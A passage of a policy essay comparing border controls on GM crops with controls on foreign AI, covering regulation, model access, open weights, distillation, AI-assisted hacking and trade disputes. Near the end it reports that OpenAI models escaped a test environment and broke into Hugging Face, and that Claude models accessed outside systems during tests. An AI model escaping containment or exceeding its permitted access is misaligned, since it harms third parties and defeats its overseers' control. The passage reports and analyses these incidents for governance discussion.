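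Accounts differ on who would bear this cost. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues report a roughly equal split between producers and consumers. The journal version, *The Economic Impacts of Regulatory Delays on Trade and Innovation*, found that delay shifts gains from consumers to producers and that consumers in the main importing countries lose especially heavily. If so, the heaviest losses fall in the countries whose regulators cause the delay. Shoppers there would see only slightly higher food prices, which helps explain why voters seldom demand faster approvals.

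Approval costs also stop some products from being developed at all. An industry survey put the whole cost of discovering, developing and authorising a new trait at $136 million, of which regulatory work accounts for about $35 million. Phillipson and Smyth cite the $136 million as the cost of approval in the main markets. Even $35 million is too much for most universities and small companies. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues say the regulatory burden discourages work on fruit, vegetables and subsistence crops, whose markets are small, and concentrates the industry in fewer companies. Launch stewardship adds to the cost, because a developer needs approval in every major import market, however few seeds it expects to sell.

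Importing governments gained power over farming abroad. American regulators can approve a modified soybean, but American farmers usually cannot buy it until China and the EU approve it too. Minigh said that China tended to approve one or two products whenever pressure from exporting governments built up, and left the rest waiting. This makes it easy to trade approvals for other favours.

Critics of the GM industry reject this way of counting. In the *Civil society statement for the FAO Technical Consultation* (2014), campaign groups argued that health and environmental risks matter more than "so-called trade disruptions". They defended every country's right to zero tolerance, which the Codex annex and the Cartagena Protocol allow. Ludlow and colleagues answer that more than 4,400 official risk assessments have found GM crops no riskier than conventional ones, so further delay does not improve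 safety.

The industry's estimates of the benefits lost to delay may also be too high for reasons unrelated to safety. Cottrell, of Beck's Hybrids, told AgriNews that Vyconic's long wait had given breeders time to put the trait into their best soybean varieties. Earlier weedkiller-tolerant soybeans reached farmers sooner but yielded less at first. Cottrell also worried that farmers would rely on just one of Vyconic's five weedkillers year after year and so breed resistant weeds, which would make the lost benefits smaller.

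Economic models also leave out the value of keeping GM crops out of the countryside, which many Europeans want regardless of the safety evidence. Their governments can reasonably accept slightly higher food prices to achieve this. But farmers in Iowa and Ontario, who have no vote in Europe, bear part of the cost.

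## Whether a country can keep foreign AI out

Officials can stop GM grain at a port, but AI reaches a country by four routes that bypass ports. A model can run on foreign servers that people use over the internet, or arrive as a file of parameters. Text and code that a model produces abroad can enter the country even if the model doesn't. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, can also act in the country over the internet from abroad.

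### Hosted access

When customers use a model hosted on its provider's servers, the provider does most of the screening by country. It can estimate a customer's location from an internet address, phone number and payment card, and turn away customers from countries where it does not offer the model. A government can order the provider to block these customers or, as in China, order local networks to block the service. It can also fine the provider, which usually has customers and income in the country to protect. Of the ways foreign AI can enter a country, hosted access is the most like a bulk crop shipment from a known exporter.

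Individuals can get round these controls with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through a server in another country. The controls work better on large organisations, because a hospital or bank is unlikely to rely on an account opened with a false address. But some organisations evade them systematically. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the White House warned in April 2026 that foreign entities, mostly in China, were using proxy accounts to copy the abilities of American models on an industrial scale.

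An internet address does not show a customer's nationality. After the American export order of June 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal checks on users' nationality. Few consumer services have such checks.

### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act binds foreign companies that place a model on the EU market, and it also covers some systems abroad whose output people use in the EU. The output rule stops a European employer from avoiding the law by paying a foreign firm to screen job applicants with a banned or high-risk system. But that rule applies to AI systems, while the duties for frontier models begin when a provider places the model on the EU market.

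The gap between the two rules matters for dangerous models. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the European law firm CMS considers it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that its provider blocks in the EU but that somebody uses to hack European computers. The Act's preamble suggests that it would not, because it describes output that the operator intends for use in the EU, and a provider that blocks the EU intends its model not to be used there.

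The Act has considerable force over models on the European market. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic, must finish a full systemic risk assessment two weeks before releasing a model and may release it only if they judge the risk acceptable. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine one that refuses. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026.

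The Act sets fines as a share of worldwide turnover, so they can exceed what a company earns from AI in Europe. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) uses the example of Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and projected about $13 billion a year from AI. The maximum fine for breaching the duties on general-purpose models, 3% of turnover, would be about $8.5 billion. Nagrath, a critic of the Act, considers this unfair to American firms, but fines of this size also give those firms a strong reason to comply.

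The threat works only if the company has something to lose in Europe. Nagrath cites a count in which American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%. A Chinese developer with no European office and hardly any European customers could ignore a fine, since courts seldom enforce foreign regulators' fines. The Commission could then do little except ask European networks and companies to stop dealing with the developer.

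### Models that reached Europe late

Frontier AI already has gaps similar to the approval gaps in the grain trade, but the developer usually creates them by holding the product back. DW reported that in 2024 Apple delayed three AI features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act (a competition law), and that Meta withheld an advanced Llama model. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was still unavailable in the EU and Britain in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

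The best count of delayed and withheld releases comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The developers delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the American release. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, about 26% of its releases in the EU. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation.

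Data protection law was the main cause of the delays, especially its rules on training models with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Britain has broadly similar data protection law but fewer delays, which the researchers attribute to lighter enforcement and quicker guidance.

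Most gaps did not affect the strongest models. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on a standard index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, to use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's website, although European developers could build on it from the first day. Delays also became rarer, and the researchers found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. By comparison, Chinese regulators took almost five years to approve MIR162 maize. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, still wants officials to treat late access as a drawback when they write AI rules, Euronews (2026) reported.

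### The survey behind the 60% figure

People arguing about European AI rules also cite a much higher figure. An opinion article published by the FII Institute, a Saudi-backed foundation, reported that nearly 60% of EU and British developers had experienced launch delays, in "a survey of over 1,000 tech firms". The article did not name its source, which was two surveys that the polling company TechnoMetrica ran for ACT | The App Association, an industry group. The 60% figure comes only from the European survey, which had 557 respondents.

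The App Association's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) reports a TechnoMetrica survey of owners and senior managers at technology firms with up to 250 employees, conducted between 26 August and 7 September 2025. About half of the firms developed AI. Of these, 14% said regulation had significantly delayed their products and 45% said it had somewhat delayed them. These results cover small firms' own apps and services, and do not measure how often OpenAI or Google released a model late.

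The result looks less dramatic when compared with American firms. In the second survey, 44% of American developers also reported delays from regulation, as The App Association acknowledges in its summary. And 61% of the European respondents expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, so they were not especially hostile to it.

The survey's sponsor had an interest in the result. Gizmodo's *Apple's Quietly Funding an 'Astroturf Lobbying Group' Claiming to Represent App Developers*, which drew on a Bloomberg investigation, reported that Apple supplied more than half of the association's estimated $9 million in sponsorship revenue in 2020. Apple was withholding features from Europe in a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, and the association criticises that law in its summary. The survey is reasonable evidence that small European developers find the rules burdensome,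 but weak evidence that the rules keep foreign frontier models out.

### Claude Mythos and the exporter's border

In the grain trade, exporting countries wanted to sell and importing countries hesitated. In April 2026 Anthropic reversed this pattern by withholding a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It gave the model only to organisations that would use it to find and repair weaknesses in software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners Anthropic named, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were all American. More than 40 other organisations received access.

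Access outside the United States was patchy. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model that month, while Germany's federal cybersecurity office had talks with Anthropic but no direct access, according to The Decoder. The EU's AI Office did not answer when asked whether it had the model. European and British banks were waiting for a model that several American banks already had, Reuters reported (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

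Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organisations, and the White House opposed the plan on security grounds, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries but did not name the partners or the countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was due to become the first EU body with access.

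The American export order came ten days later. ENISA learned that it would not get access after all, while Cisco and the American security company Dragos kept theirs (The Next Web, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). The order also cut off security experts in partner countries until the Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said the episode had unsettled national safety institutes, whose delegates wanted earlier information from Washington (Yoo, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, 2026).

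Even Britain lost its privileged position for a time. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic did not give the AI Security Institute the model to test before its launch on 1 September, although similar American organisations had it. This may have been an isolated decision, because The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* points out that the institute was still testing OpenAI's models. By November the latest version, Mythos 5.2, was open only to vetted organisations. The public could use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block some requests (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

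The exporter therefore restricted access more tightly than the importer did, though not completely. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House acted in June partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had already obtained access to Mythos. GovAI's researchers think American national security limits may now obstruct European access more than European regulation does.

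### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it. To keep one out, a government could order websites to remove the file, block foreign download sites, or forbid people and companies to use it. None of these measures would recover copies people already have. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models denied usage rights to people and companies based in the EU, but it could not stop a European from obtaining the file.

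Smuggled seed is the nearest parallel in farming to a downloaded AI model, because both can be copied repeatedly without help from the company that made the original. In the late 1990s farmers in southern Brazil brought in weedkiller-tolerant soybeans from Argentina, which Brazil did not allow them to grow, and saved part of each harvest to plant again. By 2003 so much of the crop was illegal that the government let farmers sell it.

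A model file's origin can also be hard to trace, because developers adapt open-weight models and publish the results under new names. By March 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026). Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 and disclosed only later that it had built it on Kimi, a model from Beijing's Moonshot AI (Nextgov, *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026). A laboratory can identify MIR162 maize from its DNA, but inspectors have no comparable routine test for a retrained and renamed model.

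The Republican chairs of two US House committees published a joint report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month inquiry into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. They found that American firms, from start-ups to some of the largest companies, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also found that much of this use was hard to track and that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. The chairs described the free release of models as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent.

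They compared the models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a model is harder to remove than a radio mast, because companies can rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

Even so, the chairs did not propose a general ban. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The chairs also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and an American open-weight programme to compete with the Chinese one. A bill already before Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise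 the risks of Chinese ones without banning them (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

The narrow ban is more practical than a general one because the government can require its own contractors to declare which models they use, and cancel contracts over false declarations. Airbnb could still use Qwen to answer customers. The approach resembles identity preservation in the grain trade. The ban would fail where a supplier does not know which models its own suppliers used, which is why the chairs want the list of models first.

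Open models, including Chinese ones, mostly reach European users through GitHub and Hugging Face, which CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes as American-anchored infrastructure. This also gives the United States an advantage that Europe lacks, because Washington could order these sites to remove a model. Removal would inconvenience ordinary users everywhere, but determined users could still get the model from a Chinese site or from someone who had kept a copy.

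### Text, code and training data

A model's outputs are even harder to stop. They include a report a consultant drafts with AI in Singapore, a program a contractor writes with it in India, and the answers a developer collects to train another model. Once someone copies AI-written text into an ordinary document, nothing reliably shows that a machine wrote it. China requires providers to label AI content, but a label in a file's metadata is lost when the text is copied.

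A government can fine the local company that uses a foreign AI system's output, as the EU does when a company relies on a foreign system for high-risk decisions. That works when the use is visible, for example when an employer uses AI to reject job applicants, but it works badly when the output is a few hundred lines of code inside a large program. The closest match in the grain trade is the unlabelled meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed.

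Training data raises a different problem, because a model trained on enough of a foreign model's outputs can gain much of its ability. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. On 22 July 2026 the White House's science adviser said that Moonshot AI might have run a covert platform to do this to American models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Providers can look for suspicious patterns of questions and close accounts, but each question may look like ordinary use, and the customer may use many proxy accounts. Even if an American developer withholds its model from China, some of the model's abilities can therefore end up in a Chinese model that Americans download.

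### Agents working from abroad

An AI agent can act in a country where it is not sold. It can open accounts, send messages, buy goods or break into computers from a server abroad. Control therefore falls to whoever runs the website or network it tries to use. They can demand proof of identity, limit the number of requests, or refuse agents altogether. The Record reported in November 2026 that United Airlines would block customers from using AI agents because of cyber threats.

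Such blocks stop honest agents more reliably than malicious ones, since a malicious agent can imitate a person using a browser. A country could filter foreign traffic, as China does, but this would greatly harm ordinary business. The government could prosecute the person who sent the agent if it could find them and their own country cooperated. Whether it could fine the model's provider depends on how far the AI Act reaches, a question CMS raised that remains unresolved.

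An attacker abroad can send an AI agent across a border the way pollen drifts across one, without a ship, seller or invoice, so an import ban does not stop it. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the provider has records of its activity and can shut it down. Anthropic, for example, normally keeps customers' data from its Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. If the agent runs on an open-weight model on the attacker's own hardware, no provider has any records.

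### The failed controls on encryption

The United States has already tried to stop software from crossing borders. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024), describes the US attempt to restrict encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Until the 1970s, only governments had much use for encryption. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets without first sharing a key, and businesses began to want encryption too.

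The National Security Agency (NSA) feared it would no longer be able to read foreign communications. It failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. It then turned to the export rules for weapons, warning that a scientific symposium on cryptography would break them. Congress held hearings about the harassment of scientists. In 1979 the NSA changed its approach and discussed its concerns openly with academics, who accepted a limited national security review.

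That agreement lasted while the technology had few commercial uses. For two decades the government classed encryption as a munition and refused to let strong products be exported unless they kept a spare key for authorised requests. Meanwhile, banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on strong encryption, and American software firms complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals. The National Academies concluded in a 1996 report that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks. New legislation and court cases about free speech weakened the controls, and the government removed most of them within a few years.

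Vermeer finds that the US export controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but the users whom the NSA most wanted to stop could still get it. The controls also damaged security at home. To comply, engineers built weak "export-grade" options into common standards, and security researchers were still finding resulting weaknesses in 2023, in a radio system that police and emergency services use. Vermeer concludes that governments can control physical things much more easily than information, and urges caution about governing AI the way the United States governed encryption.

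Open-weight models are much like encryption software, because anyone can copy them once they are published. An American ban on publishing weights might also face the free-speech arguments that helped to end the encryption controls. The June 2026 order on hosted models repeated one of the mistakes of those controls, because it was aimed at foreigners but cut off Americans as well. In other respects, AI is easier to control than encryption. A skilled programmer could write encryption software from a published paper, but training a frontier model takes a large data centre, and running the biggest open-weight models takes costly chips. Both are physical, so governments can inspect or withhold them.

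### Which routes a border can hold

A government can enforce its rules on foreign AI when it can penalize someone who has something to lose. Hosted access is therefore the easiest route to control, at least for established companies and large customers. The EU can enforce its AI Act against American providers about as well as it enforced its food rules against grain exporters, and with less work, because a handful of companies supply nearly the whole market. Persistent individuals and foreign intelligence services will get around the rules, but they will not change which AI most Europeans use at work.

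A government can keep a foreign open-weight model out of its ministries, its contractors and perhaps its power grid, but it cannot keep the model file out of the country. A trading country would not accept the border controls needed to block a foreign model's outputs, though it can control their use where a local firm openly relies on them for a decision that the law already regulates. Import law hardly affects foreign AI agents, so each network has to rely on its own defences against them.

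Control over hosted models also becomes less useful over time. CEPS observes that a developer's restraint works only until open models catch up, and the same is true of a government's restrictions. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release five months earlier. If that interval is typical, blocking a dangerous hosted model keeps its abilities out for only months, whereas Europe has kept most GM crops out of its fields for nearly thirty years.

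## Whether weak rules in one country harm another

A government with strict AI rules still has to worry about lax rules elsewhere, because it cannot keep out every foreign model. How much it should worry depends on where the harm falls. The lax country's government has its own reasons to tighten its rules if most of the harm falls there, but it may have none if most falls abroad.

### An invented example

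Suppose a country's developers sell AI models at home and abroad, and would save $10 billion if their government let them skip safety tests. Skipping the tests would also cause $30 billion in expected harm, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The tests would therefore leave the world as a whole $20 billion better off in expectation.

Suppose 80% of the harm falls on the country's own people. Skipping the tests would then save them 10 but cause them 24 in harm. A government that cares only about its own citizens will require the tests, so no treaty is needed.

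Now suppose only 20% of the harm falls at home. The country bears 6 of the 30 in harm and saves 10, so it gains 4 by skipping the tests, while people abroad lose 24. The weak rule serves the government's own voters, so it isn't a mistake on the government's part. With these figures, a country gains by skipping the tests whenever less than a third of the harm falls at home.

Other countries can change that choice with any penalty that costs the lax country more than 4, such as a tariff that costs it 5. They could also pay it slightly more than 4 to run the tests and still be almost 20 better off. Trade pressure or a bargain can therefore achieve what a treaty would.

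But the threat works only if the lax country believes it. Suppose the tariff also costs the country that imposes it 3 in higher import prices. If one foreign country bears the whole loss of 24, it has good reason to spend 3. If twelve countries lose 2 each, none gains by acting alone, although together they lose 24. They would have to agree on how to share the cost of the tariff, which is already close to a treaty. If the tariff cost them more than 24 in total, they would be better off accepting the harm, and the lax country would have no reason to believe the threat.

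### When the example becomes less tidy

The example has only one lax country. Suppose instead that ten countries each bear 20% of the harm they cause, and the rest falls evenly on the other nine. Each country gains 4 by skipping the tests, whatever the others do. But when all ten skip them, each saves 10 and suffers 6 in harm from its own models and 24 from the others', leaving it 20 worse off than if all had tested. Trade pressure works badly here because every country that might impose a penalty is also lax. A treaty requiring the tests would leave all ten better off.

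When harms overlap, one country's lax rules can also undermine careful rules elsewhere. If criminals need only one capable model, the first release causes most of the damage, and a second country that tests carefully prevents very little. Its tests still cost 10, so it may drop them even if it would bear most of the harm.

Governments also disagree about how large the harm is. A government that puts it at 12 instead of 30 will skip the tests even when 80% of the harm falls at home, because it expects to lose 9.6 and save 10. President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A government that expects no harm thinks it gains the full 10 by skipping the tests, so a penalty of 5 will not change its decision, but one above 10 could.

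The most serious case is a single failure that harms every country. A 1% chance of losing $3 trillion, in a pandemic for example, also has an expected cost of $30 billion. A country with a quarter of the world's income might bear a quarter of that, or $7.5 billion, and would still skip the tests. If the chance rose to 2%, its share would be $15 billion and it would test without outside pressure. Even then, a country with 2% of the world's income would expect to lose only $1.2 billion.

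As the danger grows, the largest economies gain their own reasons to be cautious well before small ones do. This is mildly encouraging, since nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, but it depends on both governments believing the estimate. Other countries could not rely on compensation afterwards, because hardly any government could pay $3 trillion. They would have to impose any penalty when tests were skipped, before any harm occurred.

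### Genetically modified crops and the genes that travel

GM crops mostly resemble the case in which 80% of the harm falls at home. Critics feared damage to insects and wild plants around the fields, weeds that survive weedkillers, and farmers' dependence on a few seed companies, all of which fall mainly on the country that grows the crop. Any food safety risk extends to people who eat imported grain, but their government can assess the grain and refuse it. If the crops are about as safe as conventional ones, as most official assessments have found, the total harm is also small. The trade losses over corn gluten feed, flax and MIR162 maize did cross borders, but they arose because countries' rules differed, and nobody had shown that the plants hurt anyone.

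Gene flow, the movement of genes from one plant population into another, is the exception. Mexico stopped issuing permits to plant GM maize in 1998. In 2001 the biologists David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported in Nature that they had found modified genes in native maize in the mountains of Oaxaca. The most likely source was American grain that Mexico imported as food and some farmers probably planted. Nature said in 2002 that the evidence had not been strong enough to justify publication. A survey of more than 150,000 seeds from the region in 2003 and 2004 found no modified genes, but later studies found them in some samples.

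In 2004 the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, which the United States, Canada and Mexico had created alongside their trade agreement, advised Mexico to mill imported maize on arrival so that nobody could plant it. The commission also saw no reason to expect a modified gene to affect the diversity of native maize more than a gene from any other modern variety would. On that view, the imports mainly harmed something Mexicans value, and that harm is hard to quantify in an example like the one above.

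Other plants spread further. In the early 2000s, pollen from trials of a weedkiller-tolerant grass in Oregon fertilised plants up to 21 kilometres away. The same kind of grass later escaped from fields in Idaho and spread across the Snake River into Oregon, where farmers who had never planted it had to control it as a weed.

Governments have written international rules for this exception but left most other decisions on GM crops to national law. The Cartagena Protocol requires a member to notify its neighbours if a GM organism may have spread across a border by accident and could do significant harm. A supplementary agreement on liability took effect in 2018. Since 2017, EU countries that grow GM crops have had to prevent contamination of fields in neighbouring countries that ban these crops, unless geography makes this unnecessary.

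### Sorting the harms from AI

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Their 2026 report focuses on risks at the frontier and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition covered. Most of the omitted subjects are local, though carbon emissions cross borders.

A country can deal with some harms from foreign AI by itself. An American hiring tool may treat French applicants unfairly, for example, but France can regulate the French employer that uses it, so it does not need American cooperation. Cooperation is needed only when the victim's government has no power over anyone who could have prevented the harm.

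| Harm | Where it falls | What the victims' government can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair hiring or lending | Where the employer or bank operates | Regulate the employer or bank |
| Bad advice, loss of privacy | Where the user lives | Regulate the service, if it has local customers |
| Job losses | Mostly where firms adopt AI, partly abroad through trade | Tax, retrain, support incomes |
| Fraud and manipulation | Wherever the target lives | Regulate banks and platforms, but seldom reach the sender |
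| Hacking | Any connected organisation | Improve defences |
| Chemical attack | The place of the attack | Control materials and watch for plots |
| Engineered pandemic | Potentially everywhere | Prepare, but probably not stop the spread |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Possibly far from the developer | Very little, if the developer is abroad |

The European Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted by Fortune (2026), includes both risks that easily cross borders (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and hacking) and risks that are easier to control locally (manipulation and threats to fundamental rights). European courts and regulators can protect fundamental rights from most uses of AI inside Europe, whoever built the model, but they have much less power over a virus made elsewhere.

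One model can cause several of the harms in the table, so a government cannot always relax its rules on local harm while keeping those on shared harm. Tests for hacking ability address shared harm, while tests for bias mostly address local harm, so countries can set different standards for bias with little harm to one another.

### Attacks with cheap open models

The best evidence so far that harm from AI crosses borders comes from hacking. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, published a warning about AI-assisted attacks, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the agency had seen "a marked rise" in these attacks since September, with effects ranging from outages to attackers taking over systems. Attackers were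 combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer unauthorised access to hosted models.

Johnson also quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In one case an attacker gave an agent only basic instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina. Even older open models are good enough for such work, and Johnson gives China's DeepSeek as an example. If the attacker used a Chinese model, the attack harmed a country with no say in China's AI rules.

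It is harder to say how much of this harm comes from weak rules. Developers released the older models before hacking by AI became a serious concern, and those models might have passed a safety test at the time. Stricter rules now would affect only future models. The resellers are a different problem, because they get around access restrictions that providers already impose.

A country harmed by an AI-enabled attack may also not know which country's rules were too weak. On 22 October the European Commission detected an attack that it described as AI-generated. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff systems for more than ten days, though investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The tool was publicly available. A month later the Commission had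 still not identified the attacker (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). Unlike in the invented example, where everybody knows which country skipped its tests, the EU could not have said which government to penalise.

### Whether ordinary security is enough

The same British warning contains the best argument against alarm. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. The attacks were also noisy, so they were easier to detect. The agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. If so, potential victims can protect themselves without other countries changing their laws, and the shared harm may be much smaller than people fear.

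In the example, if every organisation followed good practice and that stopped nine-tenths of the harm, the expected loss would drop from 30 to 3. Tests that cost 10 would then be a waste of money, and a country would be right to skip them. If only half of the organisations followed good practice, and the harm were spread evenly across all organisations, the loss would still be 16.5. The tests would then be worth having overall, but a country that bore 20% of the harm would still skip them.

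Many organisations neglect the basics. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said that significant incidents still happen "because the fundamentals are not in place" (RUSI, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). On 3 November he warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC reported a marked rise three weeks later.

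The reassurance also applies to the attacks of autumn 2026 and may not last. The NCSC said that future tools might be quieter. David Chismon, who co-wrote the warning, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not mature enough to rely on. In December the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, is more hopeful about the long term. He compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but clears the undergrowth that feeds such fires. If he is right, much of the harm is a one-time cost of replacing neglected systems.

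Even then, the hospital in Argentina has to pay for better security, while the developer and its government pay nothing. The EU's rule on GM crops near borders instead puts the burden on the country growing the crops. Relying on victims to defend themselves is reasonable when protection is cheap and they can afford it, which is truer of British banks than of clinics in poorer countries. It also works only for hacking, because a software update can't protect people from a new biological virus. The case for a shared minimum standard is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for most hacking.

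### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 involved no outside attacker. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. Days later Anthropic said its Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the European Commission before the incidents became public, according to officials quoted in a news report carried by the exchange operator Euronext.

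Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen has said that such incidents are often international and likely to recur.

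On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open that month or in January, and could end in fines.

These incidents are good evidence that harm can spread outside an organisation, and probably across a border, without anyone intending it. They are weaker evidence against lax national rules, because both companies sell in Europe and already had duties under the AI Act. They also show that the invented example is wrong to treat safety tests as purely protective. The harm happened during tests, so a rule that required more testing without setting a standard for containment could make things worse.

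The AI Act may not cover testing before release, because it exempts research and some lawyers told reporters that the exemption includes such testing. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg, which Stanciuc cites, that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act covers a model once it is on sale but not while an American laboratory is testing it, even if the test goes wrong on a European network.

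If the Commission prevails, the AI Act will work like the penalty in the example, because its maximum fine probably exceeds anything OpenAI and Anthropic save by containing their tests less carefully. The EU would need no treaty, and collecting a fine would cost it much less than imposing a tariff or a ban on American models. But if Washington treats the fine as an attack on American companies and retaliates, the EU has to include the cost of that retaliation in the cost of enforcing its rules.

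## Trade pressure over AI and digital rules in 2025 and 2026

By early December 2026 the United States had not imposed tariffs on the EU over the AI Act. It had repeatedly threatened tariffs over other European rules, and in July President Trump announced an investigation into the EU's fines on American technology companies. The rules in question are easy to confuse:

- The AI Act sets duties for companies that develop or use AI.
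- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for the largest online platforms, known as gatekeepers.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers how online services handle illegal and harmful content.
- Digital services taxes are national taxes on the revenue of large internet companies.
- Climate and supply-chain laws make companies check their suppliers for environmental damage and human rights abuses, or charge importers for carbon emissions.

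The Commission also fines technology companies under ordinary antitrust law, which is much older than any of these.

### From the Turnberry deal to the threat of 100% tariffs

On 27 July 2025 Trump and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed a trade deal at Turnberry in Scotland that set a 15% tariff on most EU goods entering the United States. Digital rules then helped delay the written version, because the United States counted them as "non-tariff barriers" and EU officials wanted to protect them, according to TRT World's *EU resists US pressure on digital law in trade deal talks* (2025). In the joint statement of 21 August, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not name the AI Act, the DMA or the DSA. The statement did name the EU's supply-chain laws, which the EU promised to keep from unduly restricting trade.

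On 5 September 2025, Trump threatened to open a Section 301 tariff investigation over EU antitrust law, after the European Commission had just fined Google $3.5 billion (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). In October the United States sent the EU new demands on digital, climate and corporate compliance rules, which EU officials considered maximalist, according to The Irish Times' *EU sees new US trade demands hollowing out deal struck by Trump* (2025).

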